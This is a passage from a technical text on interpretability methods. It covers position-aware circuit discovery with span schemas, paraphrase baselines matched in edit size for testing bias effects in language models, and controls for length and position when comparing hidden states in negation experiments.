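|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The sum ranks B above A, although A has the strongest effect at any single position. Haklay and colleagues measured how often such cancellation matters in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They ranked the connections with and without cancellation across positions and compared the top 1% of each list. These top portions differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between lists from different samples of prompts scored the same way.

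Their method scores each connection separately at each position. To combine scores from several prompts, it needs positions that play the same role in all of them. For prompts of different lengths, they define a schema, an ordered list of named spans that covers the whole prompt. In their example about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject", whatever their token counts. The score for a connection between two spans is

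$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level connections in prompt $x$ that run between the two spans, and $g_x$ is their estimated effect. To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues translate its spans back into the tokens of each prompt and disable every connection outside it.

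Circuits that took position into account matched the full model's predictions with far fewer connections than those that didn't. This was true for the year task in GPT-2 small, the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and a task about gender bias in Llama 3 8B. In the year task, the reduction was several orders of magnitude. Some of the reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position. But the smaller circuits still matched the model's predictions, so most of those copies were unnecessary.

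The spans have to be narrow enough for the task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schema for the year task from the prompts alone, it put all four digits of the first year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. After Haklay and colleagues told Claude which tokens had the most influence on the output, it split the year as the human schema did, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from the human schema.

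Length can still matter within a span. A two-token subject and a three-token verb phrase have six token-level connections between them, while two single-token spans have one. The formula adds these connections up, so if they have the same sign, longer spans get higher scores. Effects with opposite signs can cancel within a span, as they can across a whole text.

Schemas also require spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had to separate prompts that begin with "John and Mary" from those that begin with "Mary and John", because combining them would have required one span for both names. For the same reason, an active sentence and its passive paraphrase can't share a detailed schema. A researcher who only compares hidden states can match spans in any order, but a span that moves has different words before it.

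### Paraphrases of equal edit size

Even when tokens align perfectly, a comparison can't separate the effect of a change in meaning from the effect of the change in wording that produces it. In another test, with freer edits, Eliasof found that rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes changed the covariance maps more than edits that altered it. Comparisons of hidden states therefore need a baseline, such as paraphrases that match the edits in size, which Yang and colleagues used for model answers.

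Yang and colleagues define the size of an edit as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original into the edited text, divided by the original's token count. They then had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the original by about the same amount. GPT-5.2 was told the size of each attempt and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If none did, they kept the closest one that did not exceed the target.

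| Size of the targeted edit | Paraphrases | Within tolerance | Average shortfall of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% of tokens | 157 | 97.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5–20% | 47 | 100% | none |
| Over 20% | 196 | 21.9% | 27.4 points |

The method works well for edits of one or a few words. In a 58-token patient description, swapping the patient's gender changed one token, and GPT-5.2's first attempt at a paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Rewriting the same description in colourful language took 222 token operations, but the best paraphrase reached only 142.

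All paraphrases outside the tolerance changed too few tokens, and larger edits disturb the model more. Llama 3.1 8B reversed its answer on whether a patient can manage at home in 6% of cases when harmless paraphrases changed 5% of tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. A paraphrase that changes too few tokens therefore makes the targeted effect look larger by comparison. This shortfall can't explain why an effect fails to exceed the baseline, but it makes an effect that does exceed it less certain.

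Few of the effects that Yang and colleagues tested exceeded the baseline:

| Data | Targeted edit | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | Gender or writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| Decisions such as who gets a loan or a job | Gender, race or age | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
| Short biographies | Gender | Clear shift between "professor" and "nurse" |

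All five significant triage results were for colourful language in Llama 3.1 8B, where many of the paraphrases were too small. But half of the paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target size, so Yang and colleagues doubt that the mismatch explains the effect. In the second dataset, some effects looked large before the comparison, up to one unit of log-odds.

Some real effects are still detectable against the baseline, as the result for biographies shows. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about half a unit in two Qwen3 models. This rarely changed the answer. In Qwen3 32B, gender swaps changed it only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The shift in log-odds was detectable because it was in a consistent direction.

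#### Extending the baseline to hidden states

Yang and colleagues did not test their baseline on hidden states. To extend it, a researcher would need, for each original $x$, an edit $x'$ that changes the meaning and a paraphrase $x''$ of the same size. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = D(x, x') - D(x, x'')$$

where $D$ is the average distance between hidden states at aligned tokens. If $\Delta$ is positive on average over many texts, the targeted edit changes the hidden states more than rewording does.

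Matching edit size isn't enough for this purpose, because a paraphrase with an edit of equal size can still have a different length. The position of the edit also matters. In the patient description, the gender appears near the start, as "28F", while "somewhat" comes more than halfway through, so the gender edit can change many more hidden states even though both edits replace one token.

The cleanest solution is to replace the same token in both versions. In "The big dog slept", replacing "big" with "large" preserves the meaning, while replacing it with "small" changes it. If all three adjectives are single tokens, the versions have the same length and differ only at the adjective's position. The researcher can then compare the hidden states at "dog" and "slept", where the words are identical. One sentence is weak evidence, because "small" might differ from "big" in frequency or typical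 use as well as in meaning, so the test needs many different words.

A distance also ignores direction, which the biographies suggest can be more informative. Yang and colleagues changed some biographies from male to female and others from female to male, then estimated the shift towards either gender. If swapping words makes any biography slightly unnatural, that effect is the same in both directions and cancels when the two groups are equally large. But if one gender's version is always longer, the length effect reverses along with the gender and does not cancel, so the paired versions still need equal token counts.

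### When the property needs its own word

Versions of the door sentences that avoid the extra word for negation change something else instead (again with one token per word):

| Without negation | With negation | Tokens | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open | The door is not open | 4 and 5 | Length, position of "open" |
| The door is now open | The door is not open | 5 and 5 | "Now" adds a reference to time |
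| The door is always open | The door is never open | 5 and 5 | "Always" becomes "never", not simply "not always" |
| The door is open | No door is open | 4 and 4 | First token, one door or all doors |
| The door is open | The door is closed | 4 and 4 | An opposite word replaces the negation |

Each equal-length pair tests something slightly different from the first pair. If a model separates "always" from "never", for example, it may be representing how often something happens, and the result may not apply to "not".

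Forcing the lengths to match can also produce unnatural text. "Door is not open" has as many tokens as "The door is open", but it sounds like a note or a headline. It also begins with a different word, which may be the attention sink if the model has no start marker. If every negated sentence lacks its article, the missing article replaces the extra token as a confound. Zhang and Nanda's results with noise show that unfamiliar input can disturb a model's usual processing, though an awkward sentence is much less disruptive than random noise. A researcher can check for unnatural wording by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. A consistent gap would suggest a problem, although negation itself may also make a sentence less probable.

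For negation, it may be better to accept the extra token and measure its effect separately. Suppose the researcher inserts several other words where "not" would go, such as "now", "still", "often" and "clearly". Let $h_0$ be the hidden state of "open" in the plain sentence, $h_{\text{not}}$ its hidden state after "not", and $\bar h$ its average hidden state after the other words. Then

$$h_{\text{not}} - h_0 = \big[h_{\text{not}} - \bar h\big] + \big[\bar h - h_0\big]$$

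The second bracket estimates the effect of inserting a word at that point, including the shift and the added competition for attention. The first bracket compares sentences of equal length and estimates the effect specific to "not". Using several words reduces the influence of any one word's meaning, but whatever the words have in common stays in the estimate.

For a baseline, the researcher can also leave out one inserted word at a time and measure how far the hidden state of "open" with that word is from its average with the others. If the state with "not" is no further from the average than the state with "still" or "often", the comparison gives no evidence that negation changes the representation of "open" more than an ordinary adverb does.
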